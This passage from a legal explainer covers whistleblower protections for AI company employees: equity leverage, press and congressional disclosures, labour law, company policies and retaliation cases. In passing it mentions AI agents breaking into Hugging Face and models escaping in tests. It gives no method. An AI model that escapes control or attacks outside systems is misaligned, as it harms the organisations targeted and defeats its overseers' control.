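A former AI researcher with a similar contract could face such an order within days of giving an interview. She might have a better defence than Wynn-Williams, whose agreement predates California's 2022 restrictions on exit agreements. That defence would apply only if the interview concerned something she reasonably believed was unlawful. If she criticised a reckless but lawful decision, an arbitrator would have less reason to refuse the company's request.

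### Equity as leverage

A company can discourage criticism through its control over equity, even if no contract mentions it. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so staff usually have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors buy shares from employees. The company decides when to hold one and who may take part.

OpenAI's earlier rules show how much this discretion can be worth. In at least two tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity while current employees could sell up to $10 million, according to Newsio (2024). Former employees also typically had to wait months longer to sell. Some worried about another provision that seemed to let the company buy back their equity "at its sole and absolute discretion" for what it considered fair market value. Fortune (2024) reports that earlier sales had penalised people who left for competitors.

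OpenAI changed these policies in June 2024, a few weeks after it dropped the non-disparagement clauses, and said current and former employees could now take part equally in share sales. The sums have grown since then. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported that the planned sale would include both current and former employees. An equal right to sell is worth less to someone who doubts the company will keep its policy, and former employees have no obvious way to stop it from changing the rules again.

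A company that excludes a current employee from a sale because she made a protected disclosure could be retaliating unlawfully. But she would have to find out why it excluded her, and a company with wide discretion can usually offer another reason. A former employee would first have to show that the whistleblower law she relies on still covers her.

Unvested equity creates pressure more simply, because an employee who leaves normally loses it. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), a stockbroker resigned before his restricted shares vested and lost them. The Supreme Court of California held that the forfeiture did not violate the state's wage laws because he had not yet earned the shares.

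Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, told Axios that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He did not accuse the company of threatening him and said he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He said the loss was a reason to believe him, since he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. Other researchers might have waited the two months before speaking, even about a danger they thought was urgent.

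Anthropic's November listing removes part of this leverage, because its staff can sell vested shares on the stock market once any restrictions on early sales end. OpenAI's staff will still depend on tender offers until the company lists. At both companies, an employee who speaks out and loses her job can also lose her unvested equity.

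## Is it protected to go to the press, the public or outside evaluators?

Whistleblower laws usually don't protect an AI worker who takes a warning to a journalist, posts it online or gives it to an outside evaluator. Most of these laws cover only reports to government bodies or to people inside the company. The main federal exception is in labour law, which lets employees appeal to the public together, but only about their interests as employees.

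### The Boeing auditors who talked to a newspaper

In *Tides v. The Boeing Co* (2011), Judge Barry Silverman of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explained why the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not cover leaks to the press. Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann audited the computer controls behind Boeing's financial reports. Both repeatedly complained to managers, mainly that outside contractors were helping to design the same controls those contractors audited. They also thought that unauthorised people could alter the audit results.

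When a reporter from the *Seattle Post-Intelligencer* called Neumann and Tides in April 2007, neither replied at first because they hoped to resolve the matter within the company. Neumann later spoke to her when she came to his home. Tides sent work emails to her after a performance review that he considered unfair. The newspaper published its article in July. Boeing, which had been monitoring both men's computers, fired them that autumn for releasing company information without permission.

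Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee who causes information "to be provided" to a listed recipient, such as Congress. The auditors argued that a newspaper story may eventually get information to such a recipient. The court replied that this reading would protect a report to almost anyone and leave the list with no purpose. It compared Sarbanes-Oxley with the Whistleblower Protection Act, which protects "any disclosure" by a civil servant. The court reasoned that Congress could have used the same words in Sarbanes-Oxley but chose to protect reports to people with the authority to act on them.

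The auditors had also complained to their managers, which Sarbanes-Oxley can protect, but Boeing said it had dismissed them for their contact with the newspaper. Talking to a journalist can therefore give an employer a lawful reason to dismiss a worker, even one who has already made a protected report.

Workplace-safety law offers broader protection. In *Donovan v. R.D. Andersen Construction* (1982), a federal court in Kansas held that this law can protect an employee who tells a newspaper about hazards at work. That would help an engineer who reports that a laboratory is unsafe for its staff, but not one whose concern is danger to the public.

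### Should the law protect leaks to journalists?

Whistleblower Network News called *Tides* a "major setback for whistleblowers" in *Ninth Circuit denies protection for going to the media* (2011). Keating and Green, writing for employers in *SOX Protection Does Not Extend to Media Leaks, Ninth Circuit Rules*, saw the decision as a sign that courts will rein in inappropriate ways of disclosing alleged fraud.

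Employers have some good arguments against protecting disclosures to the press. A journalist cannot order a company to fix anything and has no duty to protect its trade secrets. If the worker is wrong, the company may suffer before anyone has checked her claim. A detailed account of how an AI model escaped could also help someone repeat the escape.

One argument for protecting reports to the press is that managers and officials sometimes ignore warnings until the public hears about them. OpenAI dropped its exit terms after press coverage, without any order from a court or agency. The court's reasoning in *Tides* also assumes that someone on the statute's list of recipients has the authority to act. That is a fair assumption for securities fraud, but it may be false for a danger that involves no legal violation. The case for excluding the press is therefore weakest for reports of such dangers,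 which AI workers also find hardest to make under existing law.

A legislature can protect some leaks without protecting all of them. British law can protect a worker who goes to the press if she reasonably believes what she says, is not acting for personal gain, and behaves reasonably in the circumstances. She must usually also have reported the problem already, or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter asked AI companies for something similar.

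### Reports to members of Congress

Sarbanes-Oxley and the two statutes for government contractors' employees protect reports to members of Congress, but Dodd-Frank does not. The aviation and consumer-product laws protect information given to "the Federal Government", which probably includes Congress.

The table compares the main laws, assuming that the worker and the subject of her report already qualify.

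| Law | A member of Congress | A journalist | An outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act (civil servants) | Yes | Yes, unless secrecy rules forbid it | Yes, unless secrecy rules forbid it |
| Sarbanes-Oxley (listed companies) | Yes | No | Possibly, if the company engaged the evaluator to investigate |
| Sections 4701 and 4712 (government contractors) | Yes | No | No |
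| California, section 1102.5 | Yes at a hearing or inquiry, otherwise unclear | No | No |
| California, SB 53's danger rule | Unclear | No | No |
| New York, section 740 | Yes, usually after telling a supervisor | No | No |
| National Labor Relations Act, section 7 | Only for joint action about working conditions | Only for joint action about working conditions | Only for joint action about working conditions |

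Members of Congress can also make a warning public without the worker having to leak it. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits and prosecution over what they say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this immunity to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. A member who publishes a worker's evidence in a hearing takes little legal risk, but the worker loses control of the evidence once she hands it over.

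### When employees may appeal to the public together

Section 7 of the NLRB's *National Labor Relations Act* lets employees act together for "mutual aid or protection" and does not list who may receive their complaints. Employees may take a complaint to a newspaper, a customer or a legislator. Open Casebook's *Self-Organization and Protected Concerted Activity* includes a case in which machinists walked out because their employer had not heated the shop. The Supreme Court held in 1962 that the company could not dismiss them for walking out.

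The activity must be "concerted", which under the *Meyers Industries* decisions of the 1980s means that an employee has to act with or on behalf of colleagues, or try to get them to act together. Section 7 probably does not apply if the engineer in San Francisco posts a warning on her own account, but it might if she and two colleagues draft it together, or if she has raised a complaint that the team agreed on.

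The Act excludes contractors, and so most freelance testers. It also excludes supervisors, meaning people who can use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees. Whether someone is a supervisor depends on their actual authority rather than their job title, so a "research lead" who only gives technical advice may be covered, while an engineer who decides what three colleagues work on may not be. Courts also exclude managers who shape company policy. Because of the exclusions for supervisors and managers, the Act often does not cover the senior staff whose warnings would carry most weight with the public.

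### *Eastex* and the reach of "mutual aid"

In *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that workers' complaints can be protected even when they go beyond a dispute with their own employer. Workers at a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a union newsletter at the plant. One part urged them to write to their legislators against putting the state's "right-to-work" law, which restricts unions, into its constitution. Another criticised the President for vetoing a rise in the federal minimum wage, although the company already paid more than the proposed minimum.

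The Court held, by seven votes to two, that section 7 lets employees try to improve their position through legislators and other outside channels, and support people who work for other companies. It rejected the company's argument that the section covers only matters an employer can control. The minimum wage was covered because raising it could indirectly raise these workers' own pay.

The Court added that the connection to employees' interests can become "so attenuated" that section 7 no longer applies, and that some speech may be "purely political". It left the NLRB to decide case by case where protection ends.

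### The disloyalty limit

Even a joint appeal made during a labour dispute can lose legal protection. Technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, were picketing over a new contract when some of them began handing out leaflets that attacked the station's programmes. The leaflets accused the station of treating Charlotte as a second-class city and did not mention the dispute. The company dismissed the technicians responsible. In *Labor Board v. Electrical Workers* (1953), usually called *Jefferson Standard* after the company, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissals because the technicians had disloyally attacked the company's product in public without connecting the attack to their working conditions.

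Mentioning the dispute helps, but it may not be enough to earn protection. In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), workers at a chain of sandwich shops put up posters that said they wanted paid sick leave and suggested that customers might be eating food made by sick staff. The NLRB sided with the workers, but a federal appeals court ruled that the posters were disloyal because they attacked the safety of the food.

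That decision is a problem for AI workers because their most important warnings are usually about product safety. A group that writes "our team is too small to monitor these tests" has a better chance of protection than one that tells customers not to trust the company's models. Either group would also need to leave out confidential technical information unrelated to its working conditions.

### Is danger to the public a working condition?

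In July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, staff at AI companies published a joint petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later listed 1,171. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could outrun anyone's ability to control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

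The petition meets several of section 7's requirements. More than a thousand people acted together, and *Eastex* allows them to appeal to the government and to join with people at rival companies. Some signatories are too senior for the Act to cover, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Many others probably count as employees.

The petition as written would probably not be protected because of its subject, though no decision on it exists. It is about losing control of AI, and the signatories did not ask for better pay, hours or staffing. The Board has already refused to protect nurses who called a hotline because they were concerned for patients, not themselves, in an overheated nursing home. The signatories could argue that automating AI research threatens their own jobs, which is at least as close to their interests as the minimum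 wage was in *Eastex*, but the petition does not mention jobs. They could also argue that an AI catastrophe would harm them along with everyone else, but that would make almost any public danger a working condition, and *Eastex* requires a link to the interests of "employees as employees".

Employees can sometimes bring complaints about public safety within section 7 by tying them to their working conditions. In *Valley Hospital Medical Center* (2007), the Board protected a nurse who had publicly criticised her hospital's staffing levels and described their effect on patients. Engineers who complained that their company assigns too few people to monitor its models, or disciplines staff who halt a dangerous test, would likewise be raising a concern about their own work as well as the public's safety.

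The petition's signatories had practical protection that the law did not give them, because a company would have struggled to justify punishing an engineer for signing a statement that its chief scientist had also signed.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed them around 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, to examine its internal records of the attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Wang was a programme manager. According to Huo, the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety leaders credits her with coining the term "pacing" for the kind of slowdown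 the July petition called for.

OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told Huo that the violations went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the details.

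The researchers' accounts differ from the company's and from one another:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denied this. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before he shared it.
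- Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with two co-authors, adds her account that she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes.

In their letter, published on 8 October, the three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving METR less access. Koch and his co-authors, who support whistleblowers, note that OpenAI had signed a White House accord two days before the dismissals. The accord committed OpenAI to working with an independent evaluator, but President Trump called its commitments only "morally binding". OpenAI says it still intends to bring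 in outside evaluators.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) described the two sides as still at odds on 23 October. No lawsuit or NLRB charge by any of the three researchers had become public by early December.

### Which laws could the three use?

OpenAI is not a listed company, so the securities laws would protect the three only if they had written to the SEC about investor fraud before their dismissal.

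California law offers more protection. SB 53 does not list METR as a recipient of protected reports, so even if all three were covered employees, they would need to have reported to someone else. A warning to their own managers could qualify if they reasonably believed that it disclosed a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53. Section 1102.5 could protect a similar internal report of any suspected violation of law. Researchers who investigated a major security breach may well have made such reports, but the public accounts do not establish this. They would also have to link those reports to their dismissals, and OpenAI would dispute the link.

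Section 7 fits their position less well. Korbak's conversations with METR were part of his assigned work, and nothing in the public accounts suggests he used them to seek better working conditions. The researchers would need to identify something they did together before the dismissals that concerned their interests as employees. Each has until about the end of March 2027, six months from the dismissal, to file a charge with the NLRB. Employees cannot sue under the Act themselves, so the Board's general counsel then decides whether to prosecute.

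Their remaining colleagues may have a better claim to section 7's protection. The letter describes current employees as "afraid to speak". If a group of them protests against the dismissals, or asks for clear written rules on talking to evaluators, it is complaining about discipline at its own workplace.

### Why evaluators are missing from the lists

Legislatures usually protect reports to people who can investigate a company or make it change its conduct. A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, and a manager can stop a test. An outside evaluator such as METR can do none of this unless the company agrees. Most whistleblower statutes also predate the practice of inviting outside groups to examine AI models.

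An employee whose company told her to cooperate with an evaluator has a good defence if it sues her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. But the company's permission does not restrict its right to dismiss her. Under the at-will rule, it can fire her for being too candid, even if she shared nothing it had told her to withhold.

Sarbanes-Oxley may contain an exception for staff at listed companies. It protects reports to a "person working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct, whereas section 1102.5 requires that person to be a fellow employee. If Anthropic engaged an outside firm to investigate a security breach, an engineer who told the firm about suspected investor fraud could argue that the firm was working for her employer. The argument would be weaker if the firm was only testing a model or stressed its independence.

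In a similar dispute in 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher. The main official reason was that he had shared a document with outside researchers, according to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a commentary on the case. Aschenbrenner said the company also told him that it would only have warned him if he had not written a memo about its security. When an employer explains a dismissal, it can be hard to tell whether the reason was an internal report or an outside conversation.

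The engineer in San Francisco can reduce this risk by asking for written instructions on what she may share. If an evaluator needs to know about a serious danger, the engineer should also report it to her manager and, where the law allows, to the attorney general. Those reports may be protected even though her conversation with the evaluator is not.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months, and then warned the public. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports his claim that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Dozens of members of Congress called for action within days.

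Coxon left before he spoke publicly, so he avoided the risk of dismissal and did not need a law protecting statements to the public. He gave up his unvested shares, his salary and his access to new evidence. Several colleagues, including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed with him while keeping their jobs. They relied on Anthropic's tolerance, since none of the main whistleblower laws covers a general warning by an individual employee on social media.

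A worker who resigns still has duties under trade secret law and the agreements she has signed. The terms that bind Coxon are not public. A former employee may also have less protection if her old employer retaliates.

Coxon also agreed to testify at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward and proposed giving them a share of any penalties resulting from their reports. Testimony can be safer than an interview for someone still employed in New York. Section 740 treats an elected local council as a public body and protects employees who testify at its hearings into practices they reasonably believe are unlawful or substantially dangerous. Employees have a duty to tell a supervisor before making a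 disclosure to a public body, but not before giving this kind of testimony.

Coxon's central claim, that AI developers fear their own technology, probably revealed no trade secret, because several of them had already said so publicly. A former engineer who described a specific test in which a model escaped would give the public much better evidence, but her old employer would also have a stronger reason to sue.

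## Do companies' own whistleblowing policies bind them?

Some AI companies promise their staff more than the law does. OpenAI, for example, tells workers that it will not punish them for reporting a danger in good faith, even if nobody has broken a law. That promise would cover the engineer in San Francisco if she worked at OpenAI. She would probably struggle to enforce it in court, because employment contracts at American technology companies usually preserve at-will employment.

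### What the companies publish

OpenAI (2026) revised its Raising Concerns Policy in January. The policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, but mentions former employees only in an appendix on the European Union.

OpenAI handles misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. If a worker reports a breach of law or company policy, an internal team investigates. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two working days and send an update within 30 days. If she reports that a model could harm customers or society, the compliance team consults experts and may pass the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. This process is meant to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI states that it is not a formal investigation. The worker might therefore learn only that her managers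 had considered the risk and decided to accept it.

Under OpenAI's policy, workers may go to any government authority, including Congress, without telling the company first. But OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure to other outsiders, including the media, as misconduct. It gave a similar reason for dismissing three safety researchers in October 2026. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that workers still may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

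Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's commitments on catastrophic risk. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people at AI companies who want to raise concerns, wrote in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that reports went to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, at the time Jared Kaplan, or to its president if they concerned him. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute, for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, that a separate internal policy covers violations of law and of other company rules. Employees with concerns outside the RSP can also use a general forum for safety suggestions, which Anthropic describes in its *Voluntary Commitments*.

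Google and Meta publish general codes of conduct but keep their detailed whistleblowing policies internal. In mid-2026, Meta was still developing a procedure for reports about catastrophic AI risk. xAI publishes no policy but has said that its employees may tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

Microsoft has a public code of conduct for all its staff. The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft among large firms that publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, but does not grade the company. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed companies to let employees complain confidentially and anonymously about accounting, but not about the safety of their models.

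The table compares the other five companies. The entries for Google and xAI rely heavily on their answers to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey that xAI completed before SpaceX bought the company.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Employees, interns, contractors | Employees, directors and apparently research partners | Employees and contractors | Employees, former employees, contractors | Employees |
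| Subjects | Misconduct and any AI safety concern | Breaches of the RSP | Violations of law and credible safety concerns | Violations of law and credible safety concerns | Violations of law |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with replies | Yes, through an outside provider | Yes | Yes, in the planned AI procedure | Yes, but with no stated technical safeguards |
| Who handles reports | Compliance and other internal teams | Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal team that can hire outside experts | For AI risks, an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | An internal team that can hire outside experts |
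| Retaliation | Forbidden, with discipline for offenders | Forbidden, with discipline for offenders | Forbidden, with discipline for offenders | Forbidden | Forbidden, with no stated penalty |
| Reports outside the company | Any government authority | Regulators, press unclear | Regulators, and the press in some cases | Regulators | Regulators |

The companies' answers about disclosures to the press warrant some caution. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the survey's broadest option, which covers disclosures to journalists and civil-society groups in certain circumstances, such as an imminent risk of serious harm. But OpenAI's policy contains no such protection outside its European appendix. The Future of Life Institute later scored the companies on protecting responsible disclosure to the media, giving Google 10 out of 10, OpenAI 5 and Anthropic 0.

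### How good are the policies?

The same index scores whistleblowing policies on 29 features. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. These averages partly measure openness, because a company scores zero on any feature for which the institute has no information. Companies also get credit for what they say about documents that outsiders cannot read, which helps explain why Google scored higher than OpenAI. At least one score looks wrong. OpenAI received zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy describes a reporting line that lets staff exchange messages with the compliance team anonymously.

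AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. AIWI had made 13 recommendations on the previous version, and found that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of them.

Some remaining gaps could matter a lot to the engineer. OpenAI describes no way to appeal the outcome, and it is unclear how independent the compliance team is from executives. The company also does not promise to waive attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential. If lawyers help review her report and OpenAI later fires her, it might use the privilege to withhold evidence she needs.

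### Do staff know and trust the channels?

No known published figures show how many AI workers know about their company's whistleblowing channel or trust it. AIWI says that many employees learn that one exists only when it is too late, but gives no number.

The closest survey evidence is about confidence in the government rather than in companies. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch cite a survey of staff at leading AI companies by AIWI, a whistleblowing charity. Every respondent was "Not Very Confident" or "Not Confident At All" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not say how many people responded, and people who answer such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues.

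AIWI has since designed a more relevant survey with Coventry University. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks about disclosure channels and barriers to speaking up. In July 2026, the newest items on AIWI's *Publications* page included no results from the survey.

The companies could collect this information themselves. In the index, all five companies in the table scored zero for measuring how well their systems work, although AIWI notes that Anthropic has promised to monitor its system and commission reviews.

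### Implied contracts

If OpenAI dismissed an engineer for a report that its policy allowed but no statute protected, she might argue that the policy had become part of her employment contract. A California court can find an implied contract in an employer's conduct and documents, even if the two sides never expressly agreed to its terms.

The leading case is *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000). John Guz had worked for the engineering company Bechtel for more than 20 years when it closed his unit and dismissed him. He argued that his long service, promotions and good reviews amounted to a promise to dismiss him only for good cause. The California Supreme Court disagreed. Bechtel's personnel policy allowed it to dismiss employees at its option, and the court thought years of good work did not by themselves show an agreement to the contrary.

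However, the court also thought that Bechtel's written rules for layoffs might have become part of Guz's contract, and it left open whether the company had broken them. This helps the engineer because she only needs to show that OpenAI promised not to dismiss her for one particular reason, not that it promised her a secure job. Its policy is fairly direct: "OpenAI will protect you from Retaliation for raising concerns in good faith."

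Her main obstacle is likely to be an at-will clause in a contract she signed. The court in *Guz* said that a disclaimer in a handbook does not always rule out an implied promise, but noted that most courts do not let such a promise override an at-will clause in a signed contract. In *Dore v. Arnold Worldwide* (2006), the same court ruled against an advertising executive who said his employer had led him to expect long-term work. He had signed a letter stating that the agency could end his employment "at any time". AIWI points out that at-will disclaimers are standard at American technology companies.

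The engineer could answer that the two documents are compatible, because her employer can dismiss her without a reason but not for the one reason it has ruled out. That reading is sensible, but New York's highest court was unsympathetic to a similar argument in *Lobosco v. New York Telephone* (2001). The employee relied on a code of conduct that promised to protect people who reported misconduct. The company's manual also stated that it was not a contract, and the court held that an employee who relies on a promise in a manual must accept the disclaimer too.

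A company can also withdraw a policy. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court let a telephone company end a job-security policy for its managers because the policy had lasted a reasonable time and the company had given them reasonable notice. On that reasoning, OpenAI could cancel its promise for future reports, but it would have a much weaker case for cancelling it after the engineer had relied on it.

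### Promissory estoppel

If the engineer has no contract claim, she might argue promissory estoppel. This doctrine lets a court enforce a company's clear promise if she reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result, even if she gave nothing in return. The company must also have been able to foresee that she would rely on the promise.

An employee who says she relied on a promise in her company's whistleblowing policy would have to show what she did differently because of it. Suppose she suspected the company of deceiving its investors and was about to write to the SEC, which would have brought her under the Dodd-Frank Act. If she used the internal channel instead because the company had promised it was safe, and the company then fired her, she would have a strong claim of reliance because she gave up a legal protection. An engineer who would have told her manager anyway has a weaker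 claim.

The at-will clause is a problem here too, because a court may decide that an employee could not reasonably rely on a promise that her signed contract appears to contradict. Even if she wins, the court can limit her damages to what she lost by relying on the promise.

A promise of anonymity may be easier to enforce. In 1982 reporters promised anonymity to Dan Cohen, a Minnesota campaign worker, who then gave them court records about an opposing candidate. Two newspapers named Cohen anyway, and he lost his job. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent him from suing, and Minnesota's supreme court then upheld an award of $200,000 based on promissory estoppel. If an AI company promised a worker anonymity and then deliberately exposed her, she could make a similar argument. An at-will clause would not contradict her claim, because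 the right to dismiss her does not include a right to reveal that she made a report.

### False promises as deception

A regulator may be able to act on a company's false promise even if the employee cannot. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat inaccurate claims about AI safeguards as deceptive. A company might be making such a claim if it advertises a safe reporting channel but routinely punishes the people who use it.

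The FTC would need to show that the claim was likely to affect consumers' decisions. Few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's whistleblowing policy, though some business customers might take it as evidence that the company will hear about faults in its models. The FTC has also acted on behalf of workers. In 2017 Uber agreed to pay $20 million to settle FTC allegations that it had exaggerated how much its drivers could earn.

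California's Unfair Competition Law may be a better fit. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist accused Nike of lying to the public about conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. The California Supreme Court voted 4–3 to let the case proceed because a company's factual statements about how its workers are treated can count as commercial speech. Nike settled before any court decided whether its statements were false. Since 2004, private individuals have been able to sue under this law only if they have lost money or property, but the attorney general can sue without such a loss. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, he already treats false assurances about safe testing as a violation.

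In both situations, the company must have made a false statement of fact or a promise it did not intend to keep, and one broken promise to one employee may not prove either. A regulator's case also might not get the engineer her job back. But if she reasonably believes that her company is deceiving the public about how it treats whistleblowers, she can report that as a suspected violation of the Unfair Competition Law, and section 1102.5 of the Labor Code may then protect her from retaliation for that report.

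### Is it wise to report internally first?

An internal channel has advantages when a danger is urgent. A manager can stop a test the same afternoon, whereas an inspector general may take months to investigate and has no power to switch off a model. The company's own experts can examine the logs and reproduce the flaw, which few government officials can do. The worker also need not take trade secrets outside the company.

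The objection to internal channels is that the company judges itself. Under Meta's planned procedure, the recipients of reports about AI risk would include the Chief AI Officer, who may have approved the project that worries the employee. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group that AIWI quotes, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels because company lawyers must put the company first.

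AIWI reports that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. Using a company's official channel therefore does not guarantee safety, but the figure is weaker evidence than it seems that reporting internally increases the risk of retaliation. AIWI also reports that 75 per cent of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had started internally, so most victims of retaliation would probably have done so even if internal reporting carried no extra risk. Employers rarely punish people for reports they do not know about.

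There is little evidence on how often internal reports succeed. AIWI and Blueprint for Free Speech have collected 22 cases from frontier AI companies. AIWI says that in most of its case studies, people raised concerns internally first and usually went outside the company only after that failed. But a concern that a company quietly fixes is unlikely to enter such a collection.

Internal channels probably work best when the company has no reason to resist, such as when an engineer finds an unknown bug that takes a day to fix. They are least reliable when a report would delay a release or embarrass the people who review it. AIWI recommends that employees consult an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern. They may also be able to use more than one channel. In California, a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that a flaw poses a catastrophic danger can send the same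 memo to her manager and the attorney general on the same day.

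## How does a dismissed worker prove retaliation, and what can they win?

Under the laws most useful to AI workers, a dismissed worker must show that her report helped cause her dismissal, and the company must then show that it would have dismissed her anyway. She rarely has to prove that her employer wanted revenge. Remedies vary much more between laws than these standards of proof do. Two federal laws double her lost pay, and a public-policy claim in California can bring punitive damages. However, she may have to bring many of her claims before a private arbitrator.

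### From the report to the dismissal

The worker starts by identifying her protected disclosure, meaning what she reported, to whom and when. A dated email that names the suspected violation is much better evidence than her memory of raising "safety concerns" in meetings.

The worker must then show that the company knew about the report, or at least suspected her of making it. Reporting anonymously can protect her, but it can also make this harder to prove. The person who signs the dismissal doesn't always have to know about the report. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about bias against a military reservist, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable if a biased supervisor brings about a dismissal that someone else orders.

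Third, she must show an adverse action, meaning some real harm to her job. Dismissal always counts, and lesser harms sometimes do. In one case, Halliburton told an accountant's colleagues that he had reported the company to the SEC. A federal appeals court upheld his Sarbanes-Oxley claim in 2014, along with an award of $30,000.

### How much must the report have mattered?

Most disputes are over whether the report caused the dismissal, because employers can usually give another reason. Suppose the San Francisco engineer makes a protected report but has also missed three deadlines, and the company says it dismissed her for missing them. Her chances of winning depend on which test of causation applies.

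| Test | What she must prove | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing factor | The report played some part | Sarbanes-Oxley, sections 4701 and 4712, California's section 1102.5 and SB 53 |
| Substantial motivating reason | The report was a significant reason | California public-policy claims |
| But-for cause | She would have kept her job if she had not reported | Workplace-safety law, and the False Claims Act in several appeals courts |
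| Sole cause | The report or refusal was the only reason | The Texas claim for refusing to commit a crime |

The tests differ most when nobody can tell what would have happened without the report. The engineer then loses under the but-for test, because she must prove that she would have kept her job. Under the contributing-factor test, she only has to show that the report played a part, and the company then loses unless it can prove that it would have fired her anyway.

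### *Murray v. UBS*

Trevor Murray researched mortgage-backed securities at the bank UBS, and SEC rules required his reports to be independent. He told his supervisor that two traders were pressing him to slant his reports. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the supervisor told him to write what the business wanted and later recommended removing him, despite having recently given him a strong review. UBS dismissed him in February 2012, about a month after his second complaint. The bank said the dismissal was part of a large round of job cuts that followed heavy losses.

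In 2017 a jury awarded Murray $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for non-financial harm, according to the law firm Proskauer. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 2024. It used "retaliatory intent" to mean something like animus, and held that an employer who treats a worker worse because of her report breaks the law even without ill will toward her. For example, a manager who likes an engineer but dismisses her because her warnings upset customers has still retaliated.

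Murray then lost on a different point. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the dismissal. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, ruled two to one that this definition was too loose, because the report must cause or help cause the dismissal. The majority gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower. Her report affected how the company handled the dismissal, but it may have played no part in the decision to dismiss her.

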